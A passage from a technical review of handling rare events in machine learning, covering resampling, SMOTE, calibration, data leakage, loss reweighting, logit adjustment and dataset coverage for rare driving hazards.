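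*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest calibration error, in a study of tree-based models on five datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. Liu sorted each model's predictions into ten bins by size, measured the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. On a dataset with 34 positive examples among 2,417, this error rose from 0.008 to 0.395 after undersampling.

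Liu attributes the error to the size of the training set, because undersampling left only about 50 examples and a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But the control sample had the same artificial base rate, so the comparison can't show whether sample size or base rate caused the error. The change of base rate alone could explain an error this large, since a model that learned only the artificial rate would give every case a probability of 50%, when the true rate was 1.4%, and would have an error of about 0.486.

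### The measure that favours SMOTE

The choice of measure explains much of why so many papers report gains from resampling even though it adds so little. The most common measure in the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined is the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of majority cases that the model gets right. Moving the threshold from 50% to 19.2% raises the G-mean of the logistic regression for ovarian tumours from about 0.55 to more than 0.7, without changing the model or its probabilities. The G-mean also does not include precision, which is usually what suffers when events are rare.

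In a benchmark of their own, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six types of model on each:

| Measure | Share of 636 comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

SMOTE also made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 comparisons. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the threshold on the original training data beat SMOTE by about 0.04 even on the G-mean.

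Researchers have proposed dozens of refinements to SMOTE. In the papers that introduce them, the new method beats the original in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. These papers are weak evidence. In about half of the 71 studies, the researchers tuned their settings on the evaluation data. Only one study included class weights as an alternative, and none measured calibration. When Intharah and colleagues reran nine of the simpler variants under a single protocol, none differed meaningfully from SMOTE in ranking.

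The same study also tested SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a newer kind of model called a tabular foundation model. Its developers trained it in advance on a great many artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. On 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and its area under the precision-recall curve by 0.032. Without resampling, TabPFN-3.5 ranked cases better than the random forest or gradient boosting did, with or without SMOTE. Better models seem to benefit less from resampling.

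### Gains for weaker models

The best case for resampling is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe in detail. Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four types of model. On average across the datasets, SMOTE scored higher than no oversampling for every model on every metric. The AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. These gains are improvements in ranking, which moving the threshold could not have produced.

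However, Kovács did not test strong combinations of trees, class weights or a tuned threshold. A 2022 comparison by Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing helped weak models but not strong ones. Single decision trees are particularly weak on unbalanced data because the pruning that keeps them simple can remove the branches for small classes.

The simulations of Carriero and colleagues contain the same pattern. These are the median AUCs for an event rate of 2%, eight measurements per patient and 1,797 training patients, of whom about 36 had the event:

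| Model | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine, but only to the level of a logistic regression trained on the original data. The simulated measurements followed bell curves, which probably favored logistic regression, and the support vector machine might have outperformed it on messier data. Even so, a developer who sees a large gain from resampling should check whether a different model would do as well without it.

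### Can recalibration repair the damage?

A developer who resamples can then try to repair the model's probabilities by recalibration, which means fitting a correction to its scores on data with the original class proportions. Published findings on whether this works seem to conflict. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that recalibration removed the overestimate in nearly every case, while Carriero and colleagues concluded that it often did not restore good calibration. Liu found that recalibration reduced the calibration error of SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained without resampling.

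Most of the disagreement comes from different corrections and standards of success. Van den Goorbergh's and Carriero's teams both added a single constant to the logarithm of the odds. This makes the predictions right on average, which is the result van den Goorbergh's team reported, but it doesn't correct predictions that are too spread out. Researchers measure that problem with the calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

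In Carriero's simulations with a 2% event rate, SMOTE reduced the calibration slope for boosted trees from 0.84 to 0.22. If a model with that slope gives one patient 100 times the odds of another, the true odds ratio is only about 100^0.22, or less than 3. Liu used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a constant, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls. Both can make exaggerated predictions less extreme.

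The base-rate formula also adds only a constant, and it did not work for SMOTE. When Liu applied it to gradient-boosting models, their error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu argues that interpolation breaks the formula's central assumption because it changes what minority examples look like as well as how many there are. A second reason may be that SMOTE had raised these models' error only slightly, so a full correction for the change of base rate would have lowered many probabilities that were not too high.

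Copied examples can cause a similar problem with very flexible models, which may give high scores to the copied points and few others. In Carriero's simulations, random forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling, but they did not in a test on real intensive-care patients. The formula is therefore safest after random undersampling, but a developer should still check the corrected probabilities against untouched data.

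Liu's results do not justify resampling followed by recalibration. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the study does not show whether recalibration would fix the undersampled ones or how well the original models would have done with it. SMOTE had improved ranking, raising the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the AUC fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. On the dataset with 34 positive examples, that would be about eight of the 27 positives available for training.

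Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of cases essentially unchanged, so resampling and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if the resampled model ranks cases better. Carriero and colleagues found a few examples of this, mainly with support vector machines and random forests after undersampling, but the benefit was slight.

### Resampling before the split

Developers judge a model on test data that it did not see in training. If they oversample before splitting the data, copies of the same hazard end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose each hazard appears ten times and a random fifth of the rows go into the test set. For a copy in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can then score well by recognising hazards it has already seen. Using SMOTE before the split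 causes a milder form of the same problem, because a synthetic training example may lie very close to the test example that helped to produce it.

This error, a form of data leakage, can make a poor model look excellent. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of predictions based on measurements of medical images, found that it inflated the AUC by up to 0.34, enough to make a score of 0.60 look like 0.94. The inflation was larger for more unbalanced datasets, which need more copies. Undersampling caused no significant bias because it creates no copies to leak.

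Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of resampling make the mistake of resampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. They cite an investigation of premature birth research that found more than 20 studies with near-perfect results. Those results collapsed when the investigators split the data before resampling.

In 46 of the 110 applications that Intharah and colleagues read in full, the researchers had also reported results on resampled test data. This distorts precision even if no copies leak between the training and test sets. The earlier hazard detector, for example, had 99% precision on a balanced test set but just under 1% on the road. Developers therefore need to set the test data aside before resampling and leave its class proportions unchanged.

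Intharah and colleagues found no study comparing real-world decisions made with and without a SMOTE-trained model, so it is still unknown whether SMOTE has improved anyone's treatment.

### At one in a million

Nearly all of these results come from tables with a modest number of columns and events with base rates of about 2% or more. The rarest events in the four calibration studies had rates between 1% and 2%. Safety-critical driving events, at perhaps one in a million, are about ten thousand times rarer. Images and video also differ from tables because the model has to learn which features matter as well as how to weigh them.

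The tabular studies also provide little evidence about how a neural network learns from batches that rarely contain an event, because logistic regression and tree-based methods typically use the whole training set at once. Andersen and colleagues included one neural network, and resampling slightly lowered its AUC, but 13.9% of the people in that dataset had the condition, so almost every batch would have contained plenty of cases. Drawing events more often could still make training a neural network more efficient when one example in a million is an event, even though it doesn't help a logistic regression when one in fifty is.

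The change of base rate, however, becomes more important. With one event per million examples, a score of 0.9 from a model trained on balanced data means a probability of about nine in a million. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm only when the score reaches 0.999. Small errors in the model's highest scores then determine whether it raises an alarm.

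Undersampling safe windows to match the number of hazards is a poor way to get those scores right, because it removes nearly all the safe windows that resemble hazards. In the dataset with 100 hazards, the developers needed a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to reach a precision of 50%. To achieve that rate, the model has to learn from safe windows that look so much like hazards that only one in ten thousand is like them. A random sample of 100 safe windows has only a 1% chance of containing even one.

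Milder undersampling is a sensible way to save computation. Suppose the developers keep all 100 hazards and a random 1% of the safe windows, or 9,999. The training set shrinks by 99% but still has about 100 safe windows per hazard. By the variance formula for logistic regression given earlier, 1 + 1/k, the estimates would lose only about 1% in precision in the simplest case. To correct the model's probabilities, the developers multiply its odds by s, the fraction of safe windows they kept. Here s is 0.01, so a score of 0.5 becomes odds of 0.01, or a probability of about 1%.

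This sample would contain only about one window of the kind that occurs once in ten thousand, so developers should keep more windows if the system needs a very low false-positive rate. They also have to drop windows at random. If they keep the ones that look most like hazards, the model may learn the difficult distinctions better, but the correction no longer holds, and they will need data with the original proportions to recalibrate the model.

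## Does reweighting the loss help in neural networks?

Undersampling discards most of the safe windows, including the few that look most like hazards. Reweighting, also known as importance weighting, keeps them all and makes errors on hazards count for more:

weighted loss = (1/n) × sum over the n examples of (weight of the example's class × loss on the example)

Developers usually set each class's weight in inverse proportion to its share of the training data. With 100 hazards in a million windows, each hazard then counts 9,999 times as much as a safe window, and the two classes have equal total weight. In theory, with unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the best possible balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class.

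Like resampling, the weights also inflate the predicted probabilities. Suppose that a fraction η of all windows with a certain appearance are hazards, and that hazards have weight w while safe windows have weight 1. The average loss on these windows is

−w × η × ln p − (1 − η) × ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × η / (1 − η)

The model therefore multiplies the true odds of a hazard by w. This raises every probability but leaves their order unchanged, so for a model that reaches this optimum, lowering the decision threshold can achieve the same result as weighting. Weights can improve the ranking only if the model falls short of the optimum. For example, a straight line cannot fit a curved pattern everywhere, and the weights influence where it fits poorly.

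### Why the effect can vanish

A large neural network may be able to give every training example the correct label with near certainty. The loss on each example then approaches zero, and it stays close to zero even when multiplied by a weight of 9,999. Since the network doesn't have to accept errors on one class to avoid them on another, the weights have no trade-off between the classes to influence.

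Many boundaries can fit the same training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on which one training finds. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss, tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2022) explains why reweighting the examples does not change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including three copies of it, and copies do not change which examples are nearest.

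A dataset with two examples shows how this happens. Put a hazard at x = 1 and a safe window at x = −1, and let the model's score be θx + b, with a positive score meaning "hazard". When both examples fit well, cross-entropy is close to an exponential:

weighted loss ≈ w × e^−(θ + b) + e^−(θ − b)

Raising θ lowers both terms, so gradient descent keeps raising it, while b approaches a fixed value of (ln w)/2. The boundary lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/θ. With a weight of 256, b approaches 2.8, so the boundary is at −0.5 when θ is 5.5 and at −0.1 when θ is 28. As θ keeps growing, the boundary approaches 0, where it would have been without weights.

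In this example, θ grows only with the logarithm of training time. The boundary needs about four billion times as much training to reach −0.1 as to reach −0.5. The effect of reweighting fades much faster than that in real networks, so convergence to a maximum-margin boundary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Tests on images and text

The evidence from real networks began with Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

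The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton calculated the 82% after taking a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the loss weights seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the starting values.

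Weight decay preserved some of the effect of reweighting, probably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not preserve it. A developer who relies on weight decay therefore has to tune it together with the loss weights, because the effect of a loss weight of 100 depends on the strength of the decay.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this work with weights of up to 128 to 1. With equal numbers of cat and dog images, the effect of weighting disappeared by about epoch 230, though weight decay again preserved part of it. When Vo removed images until one class outnumbered the other by up to 16 to 1, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without weight decay. Vo had no firm explanation for this. On a simple two-dimensional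 dataset with a ratio of 10 to 1, weighting still helped a small network after 10,000 epochs, so the effect does not always fade within a long training run.

If the weights have their full effect, a developer can correct the model's probabilities by dividing its odds by w. If the effect has disappeared, the same division would make the probabilities far too low. If the effect has only partly faded, the probabilities are hard to correct, and the developer has to recalibrate on data with the original class proportions.

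Many networks don't train for long enough for the effect of reweighting to disappear. Byrd and Lipton adapted BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually train it for three or four epochs on such a task, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Large language models typically train on most of their text about once and never fit all of it, so weights should keep working as the classical theory predicts, including inflating the predicted odds of rare cases. The cat-and-dog results don't show how much this would improve the ranking of rare cases. A direct test would train several copies of a large model for one pass, each with different weights, and compare their rankings.

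Large weights could also magnify labelling errors. If reviewers wrongly label one safe window in 10,000 as a hazard, the million-window dataset, which has 100 real hazards, gains about 100 false ones, and about half of the weight on hazards falls on mislabelled windows. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the cat and dog labels and found that the weights still made little difference by the end of training, since the network could fit the wrong labels too. But their classes were the same size, and they trained for a very long time. The danger is greater when early stopping or weight decay preserves the weights' effect, and how either method interacts with wrong labels remains an open question.

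### The order in which a network learns

If the effect of the loss weights fades, they must help earlier in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) tracked this effect in a small network trained to classify four handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Two of the digits had 100 training images each and the other two had 10, an imbalance ratio of 10.

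Without weights in the loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, where a step is one adjustment based on a batch of images. It separated common digits from rare ones by step 150 and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. When the loss weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size, the network had learned all of these distinctions by about step 70.

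To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network that can give each training example any features it likes and that minimises squared error. They wrote the labels as a table with a row for each class and a column for each example, and subtracted the average from each column. A standard technique splits such a table into separate patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Here the patterns are exactly the distinctions that the network has to learn, and those involving more examples have larger singular values. If training starts from very small random values,

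time to learn a distinction = 1 / its singular value

Weighting the loss multiplies each singular value in this formula by another factor. The table gives the learning times, in arbitrary units, for an imbalance ratio R when the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class size.

| Distinction | Without weights | At R = 10 | With weights | At R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the common digits | 1/√R | 0.32 | 1/√(R + 1) | 0.30 |
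| Common from rare | 1/√((R + 1)/2) | 0.43 | √2/(√R + 1) | 0.34 |
| Between the rare digits | 1 | 1.00 | 1/√(R + 1) | 0.30 |

Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, which is about three times as long when the ratio R is 10 and a thousand times as long when R is a million. With weights, the slowest takes at most √2 (about 1.4) times as long, whatever the ratio.

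The theory correctly predicts the order in which the network learns to separate digits, but not the time between steps. It predicts that the unweighted network will separate common digits from rare ones soon after it separates the common digits from each other, but this took nearly four times as long. Some digits are also easier to classify than others. When 0 and 1 were the rare digits, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start.

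The experiment also used stronger weights than the theorem. By the same calculation, weights in full inverse proportion to class size would reverse the order. The simplified network would learn the rare distinction first and take √R times as long to learn the common one. This may be why several groups have found square-root weights safer in practice.

Given enough time, the simplified network reaches the same fit with or without weights. Early stopping keeps the benefit of weighting because it ends training while the weighted network is still ahead. In the digit experiment, the weighted network was ahead between about step 70 and step 183. Accuracy on rare digits in the test set also rose earlier with weights, although the mathematics covers only the training data.

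Choosing when to stop training requires held-out examples of hazards. With 20 examples, a measured recall near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a developer could easily pick a version of the model that scored well by chance.

### Logit adjustment

Another approach changes the scores instead of the weights. A classifier's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability, is its logit. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract a larger amount from the scores of common classes and then choose the class with the highest

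adjusted score = f(class) − τ × ln π(class)

Here f is the logit, π is the class's share of the training data, and τ controls the strength of the correction.

Suppose that 1% of training windows are hazards and that a network gives a new window a logit of 1 for "hazard" and 4 for "safe". The predicted odds of a hazard are e^(1 − 4), or about 0.05, so the unadjusted answer is "safe". With τ = 1, the hazard score becomes 1 − ln 0.01 = 5.61 and the safe score becomes 4 − ln 0.99 = 4.01, so the answer changes to "hazard".

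In the two-class case, this is the same as setting the threshold at 1%, the share of hazards in the training data. If a missed hazard does M times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should instead raise an alarm when f(hazard) − f(safe) is greater than −ln M.

Menon and colleagues also build the correction into training. With the same 1% of hazards, the losses become

loss on a hazard = ln(1 + 99 × e^(f(safe) − f(hazard)))

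loss on a safe window = ln(1 + (1/99) × e^(f(hazard) − f(safe)))

If the window above is a hazard, its loss rises from 3.0 to 7.6, and the network has to raise the hazard score by 4.6 to bring it back down. If the window is safe, its loss falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. After training, the developer uses the scores without further adjustment. Menon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising this loss also minimises the average of the error rates within each class.

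This loss can lose its effect too. Once the network fits a hazard well, ln(1 + 99e^−m) is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 99, because both are close to 99e^−m, where m is the correct score minus the other one. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that such corrections need early stopping or a penalty such as weight decay. Adjusting the scores after training can also fail. If an overconfident network separates its two scores by 20, a correction of 4.6 doesn't change its prediction, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the network first or tuning τ.

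Logit adjustment also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for classes with few examples, because new cases can differ greatly from those in the training set.

Combining corrections for class imbalance can favor rare classes too much. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested logit adjustment with and without class-balanced sampling on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the largest with 100 times as many images as the smallest. Adding the sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%. This happens because both methods correct for the same imbalance. In the two-class example, balanced sampling already multiplies the odds of a hazard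 by 99, and the adjusted loss multiplies them by 99 again, so the system would raise an alarm at a true probability of about 0.01% instead of 1%.

### Larger margins and slower tails

With few examples of a class, a boundary that only just clears them will probably be on the wrong side of some new ones. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, give rare classes more room. Their starting point is a theoretical limit on the error for each class, which shrinks as the number of examples n or the margin γ grows. For two classes, the sum to minimise is roughly

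1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

Moving the boundary widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount. The best position makes each margin proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so a class with 10,000 times fewer examples gets a margin ten times as wide. Cao and colleagues write this into the loss, known as LDAM, by subtracting a margin from the score of the correct class:

loss = −ln [ e^(f(correct) − Δ) / (e^(f(correct) − Δ) + sum of e^f over the other classes) ], with Δ = C/n^(1/4)

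Here n is the number of training examples in the correct class, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. Cao and colleagues also fix the length of the feature and class vectors. Otherwise, the network could make all its scores so large that the margin hardly mattered.

LDAM's margin depends only on the size of the correct class. Menon and colleagues show that, as a result, LDAM does not always minimize balanced error, even with unlimited data. Any advantage it has should therefore come when data are scarce.

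Wang and colleagues change the shape of the loss instead. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as an example fits better, and their alternative falls much more slowly:

loss = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α, when m is at least β

Again, m measures how far the score is on the correct side. Below β, the loss can take any of several ordinary shapes. In the two-example dataset, with β = 1 and α = 1, gradient descent makes the hazard's margin w^(1/3) times the safe window's. With w = 256, the boundary settles at −0.73 and stays there with further training.

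Wang and colleagues prove that, for one kind of data, countering an imbalance ratio of R requires a weight of about R³. A ratio of 10 needs a weight of about 1,000, which gave nearly equal errors on the two classes in their simulation. A ratio of a million would need a weight of 10¹⁸. In a test with ten cats for every dog, they could raise the weights only to the power of 3/2 before training became unstable.

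Even so, the weights had a lasting effect in that test. When networks were trained until they fitted every example, the new loss significantly outperformed weighted cross-entropy, and it raised test accuracy by up to 9% across the experiments. Early stopping improved both losses. After careful tuning, logit adjustment did about as well as the new loss on the cats and dogs. Plain undersampling was also competitive, so a developer may not need a new loss.

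### Retraining the last layer

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, asked whether imbalance harms a network's features or only its last layer. They trained networks on photographs with different sampling rules, in which the chance of drawing an example from class j is

n_j^q / (sum of n^q over all classes)

Training examples are drawn in their natural proportions when q = 1 and equally often from every class when q = 0. If 100 windows in a million are hazards, hazards would make up 0.01% of the examples drawn at q = 1, about 1% at q = 1/2 and 50% at q = 0.

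Balanced sampling helped when the whole network trained together, but natural sampling produced the best features. Kang and colleagues therefore trained the whole network on the natural proportions for 90 epochs, froze the features, reset the last layer and retrained only that layer on balanced samples for 10 epochs:

scores = W × features + b, where only W and b change in the second stage

This simple procedure outperformed more elaborate methods on three large collections of photographs, including one with 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 images each.

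They also found that rescaling the last layer's vectors could replace the retraining, because common classes tended to have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues later showed that this pattern depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, a widely used algorithm, vector length was either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rarer classes, so rescaling did not help.

Cao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about timing. Their networks learned worse features with weights or balanced sampling from the start, so the researchers introduced the weights only late in training, when each adjustment to the network was smaller. This may be compatible with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that weights help early on, because they measured how soon a network could classify rare digits, while Cao and colleagues measured how useful the features were to a new classifier trained on plenty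 of balanced data. Early weights could help a network classify rare digits sooner but make its features less useful, if the network builds those features around a few heavily weighted examples.

It is unclear how well two-stage training would work for a single class of extremely rare events. A last layer that receives 2,000 features could probably separate 100 hazards perfectly from the safe windows by using accidental details of those 100. Some classes in the photograph collections had as few as five images, but the network could also learn general features from hundreds of other classes.

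### Rare cells

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, September 2026) compares several of these losses on medical data. Dong and Zhong trained three models to identify cell types from gene activity, using three datasets, six losses and three random starts for each combination, for a total of 162 runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

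The main score was F1 averaged over all cell types. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Focal loss, one of the six, gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. Class-balanced loss gives more weight to rare classes, but each extra example of a class reduces that class's weight by less than the one before.

| Loss | Average change in F1 | Area under precision-recall curve, rare types | Average rank out of six |
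|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 0.712 | 4.6 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | +0.026 | 0.728 | 2.8 |
| Class-balanced | +0.026 | 0.734 | 2.4 |
| Focal | +0.002 | 0.719 | 3.4 |
| LDAM | +0.022 | 0.690 | 2.6 |
| Logit adjustment | −0.016 | 0.700 | 5.2 |

The weighted losses did help here, probably because training was short. The models trained for at most 15 epochs, and Dong and Zhong kept the version with the best validation score. For one model, Geneformer, the F1 on microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain, rose from zero in every run with cross-entropy to between 0.84 and 0.87 with class-balanced or weighted cross-entropy.

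Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types but had the lowest precision of the six losses, as expected from a lower threshold. All the losses used default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. The differences in the third column are also small compared with the variation between runs.

Dong and Zhong then found that changing the loss tended to help rare types more when their absolute number of training examples was smaller. Across 19 types, the correlation between the gain and the logarithm of that number was −0.77. The imbalance ratio predicted the gain less well. The pancreas dataset had the highest ratio, at 2,822 to 1, but a multiple sclerosis dataset with a ratio of 603 to 1 gained most.

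There are two reasons to treat the −0.77 correlation with caution. Dong and Zhong left out four types on which every loss did badly, and including those types weakens the correlation to −0.53. They also defined the gain as the best result from any of the six losses minus the cross-entropy result. Scores for types with few examples vary more by chance, so picking the best of six exaggerates the gain most for those types.

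Two cell types in the multiple sclerosis data had only three training examples each, and models did not identify them reliably with any of the losses tested. Cross-entropy already worked well for types with plenty of examples. Reweighting therefore probably helps most between these extremes, when a class has enough examples to learn from but too little influence on the average loss.

Dong and Zhong suggest that better losses could still help with the two hardest types, because a simple classifier trained on the models' features identified those types better than the models did. But that classifier learned from cells in the test set, which contained 34 cells of one type and 82 of the other. Its performance shows that the features hold useful information, but doesn't show that a model could find that information from three examples.

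### Extreme ratios

Choosing weights by class frequency becomes risky well before a ratio of a million. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared weighting schemes on CIFAR-100-LT, training each network for 200 epochs. These are the accuracies on a balanced test set:

| Imbalance ratio | No weights | Inverse frequency | Inverse square root | Class-balanced | Inverse-problem method |
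|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5% | 47.7% | 47.9% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 38.2% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 36.8% | 25.3% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 43.1% |

Inverse-frequency weights helped a little at a ratio of 50 and did serious damage at 200. The method in the last column starts from a target instead of a rule about frequency. In an ideally trained network with balanced classes, every class has the same average loss, so the method looks for weights that would produce equal losses. For each class in a batch, the weight is

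w = (L̄ × L + α × w₀) / (L² + α)

where L is the average loss for that class, L̄ is the mean over the classes, w₀ is a starting weight and α controls how close the answer stays to it. A second factor gives more weight to classes that appear in fewer batches.

If α is close to zero, a class with twice the average loss gets half the normal weight. This makes the weighted losses equal, but unexpectedly, it also seems to make training focus less on the classes that are doing worst. The formula alone still raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7% at a ratio of 100, so the stated theory is probably not the full explanation. On ImageNet-LT, a larger set of photographs, a standard network trained with this method reached 46.4% accuracy overall but only 8.3% on the rarest classes.

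None of these tests used data nearly as unbalanced as driving data. At one hazard per million windows, weighting does not change how often a batch contains a hazard, but it greatly increases the hazard's influence on the loss when one appears. In a batch of 1,024 windows, a single hazard with a weight of 999,999 counts for about 977 times as much as all the safe windows combined. Cao and colleagues note that large weights can make training unstable when classes are extremely unbalanced.

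Drawing hazards more often would spread the same total influence over many batches. But if the dataset has only 100 hazards and they make up half of each batch, each one appears about five times in every batch, and the network can quickly memorise them. Square-root weights would reduce the weight on each hazard from about a million to about a thousand, but safe windows would then have a thousand times as much total influence as hazards.

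## How can rare scenarios be represented in a dataset?

Sampling and weighting only change how much recorded hazards influence training, so developers need new examples to cover hazards that nobody recorded. They also have to decide how many examples of each kind to include. The usual answer is that the data should be representative, but "representative" has two meanings.

A dataset can be called representative if each kind of situation is as common in it as in actual use, or if it contains every kind of situation the system must handle, however rare. The second property is called coverage. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

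When a danger is rare, matching how often it occurs in real driving conflicts with including enough examples of it. Suppose a dangerous scenario occurs once in ten million driving windows. A dataset of a million windows that matched real driving would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and collecting 100 examples at the natural rate would take about a billion windows. If developers instead add 100 examples to the million windows, the dataset covers the scenario but makes it look about a thousand times more common than it is.

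A large dataset can still have poor coverage. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, examined six public driving datasets in 2023. They calculated that a car travelling at 130 km/h on a dry road needs about 93 metres to stop, even if it brakes without any delay, so it has to recognise objects at least that far ahead. These are the numbers of labelled objects they found beyond that distance:

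| Dataset | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2,464 | 6 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 1,574 | 55 |
| A2D2 | 4 | 0 |
| ONCE | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 |

Of the six datasets, Waymo's had the most labelled three-dimensional boxes, at 12 million. But it came from urban streets, and its laser sensors had a range of only 75 metres, so more driving with the same equipment would not have added laser data beyond that distance.

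One way to reconcile the two aims is to store the examples of a scenario separately from the estimate of how often it occurs. The National Academies recommend that benchmark datasets divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A model should then keep the risk below a set limit for a whole range of scenario mixes. For any one mix,

risk = sum over scenarios of (share of use × chance of failure × harm)

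Suppose the model fails in 10% of the windows that contain the one-in-ten-million scenario, and each failure causes a million units of harm. The scenario then adds 0.0000001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 0.01 units of risk per window. Ordinary driving adds the same amount if the model fails once in 10,000 windows and each failure causes 100 units of harm. The 100 added examples help developers reduce and measure the chance of failure, but developers need another source, such as road statistics, for how often the scenario occurs in use. The National Academies warn that a single model built to be safe under every mix of scenarios may be extremely conservative.

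### Standards and law

Safety engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, say the data should be complete, robust, accurate and balanced. AMLAS, earlier guidance from their university, lists relevance instead of robustness. Both are researchers' advice and have no legal force. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that balance is hard to achieve because some safety-critical data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

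ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards in road vehicles that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed but fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that such hazards need to be analysed by scenario, because component failure rates do not capture them. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and aims to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. This approach favours datasets that cover many different scenarios, although no dataset can be checked against a list of unknown ones.

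ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, a type of document that ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of representative data as data whose distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and is free of biases. This definition is closer to matching frequencies, but "environment" could mean the conditions the car is designed for or those it will actually meet, which can differ.

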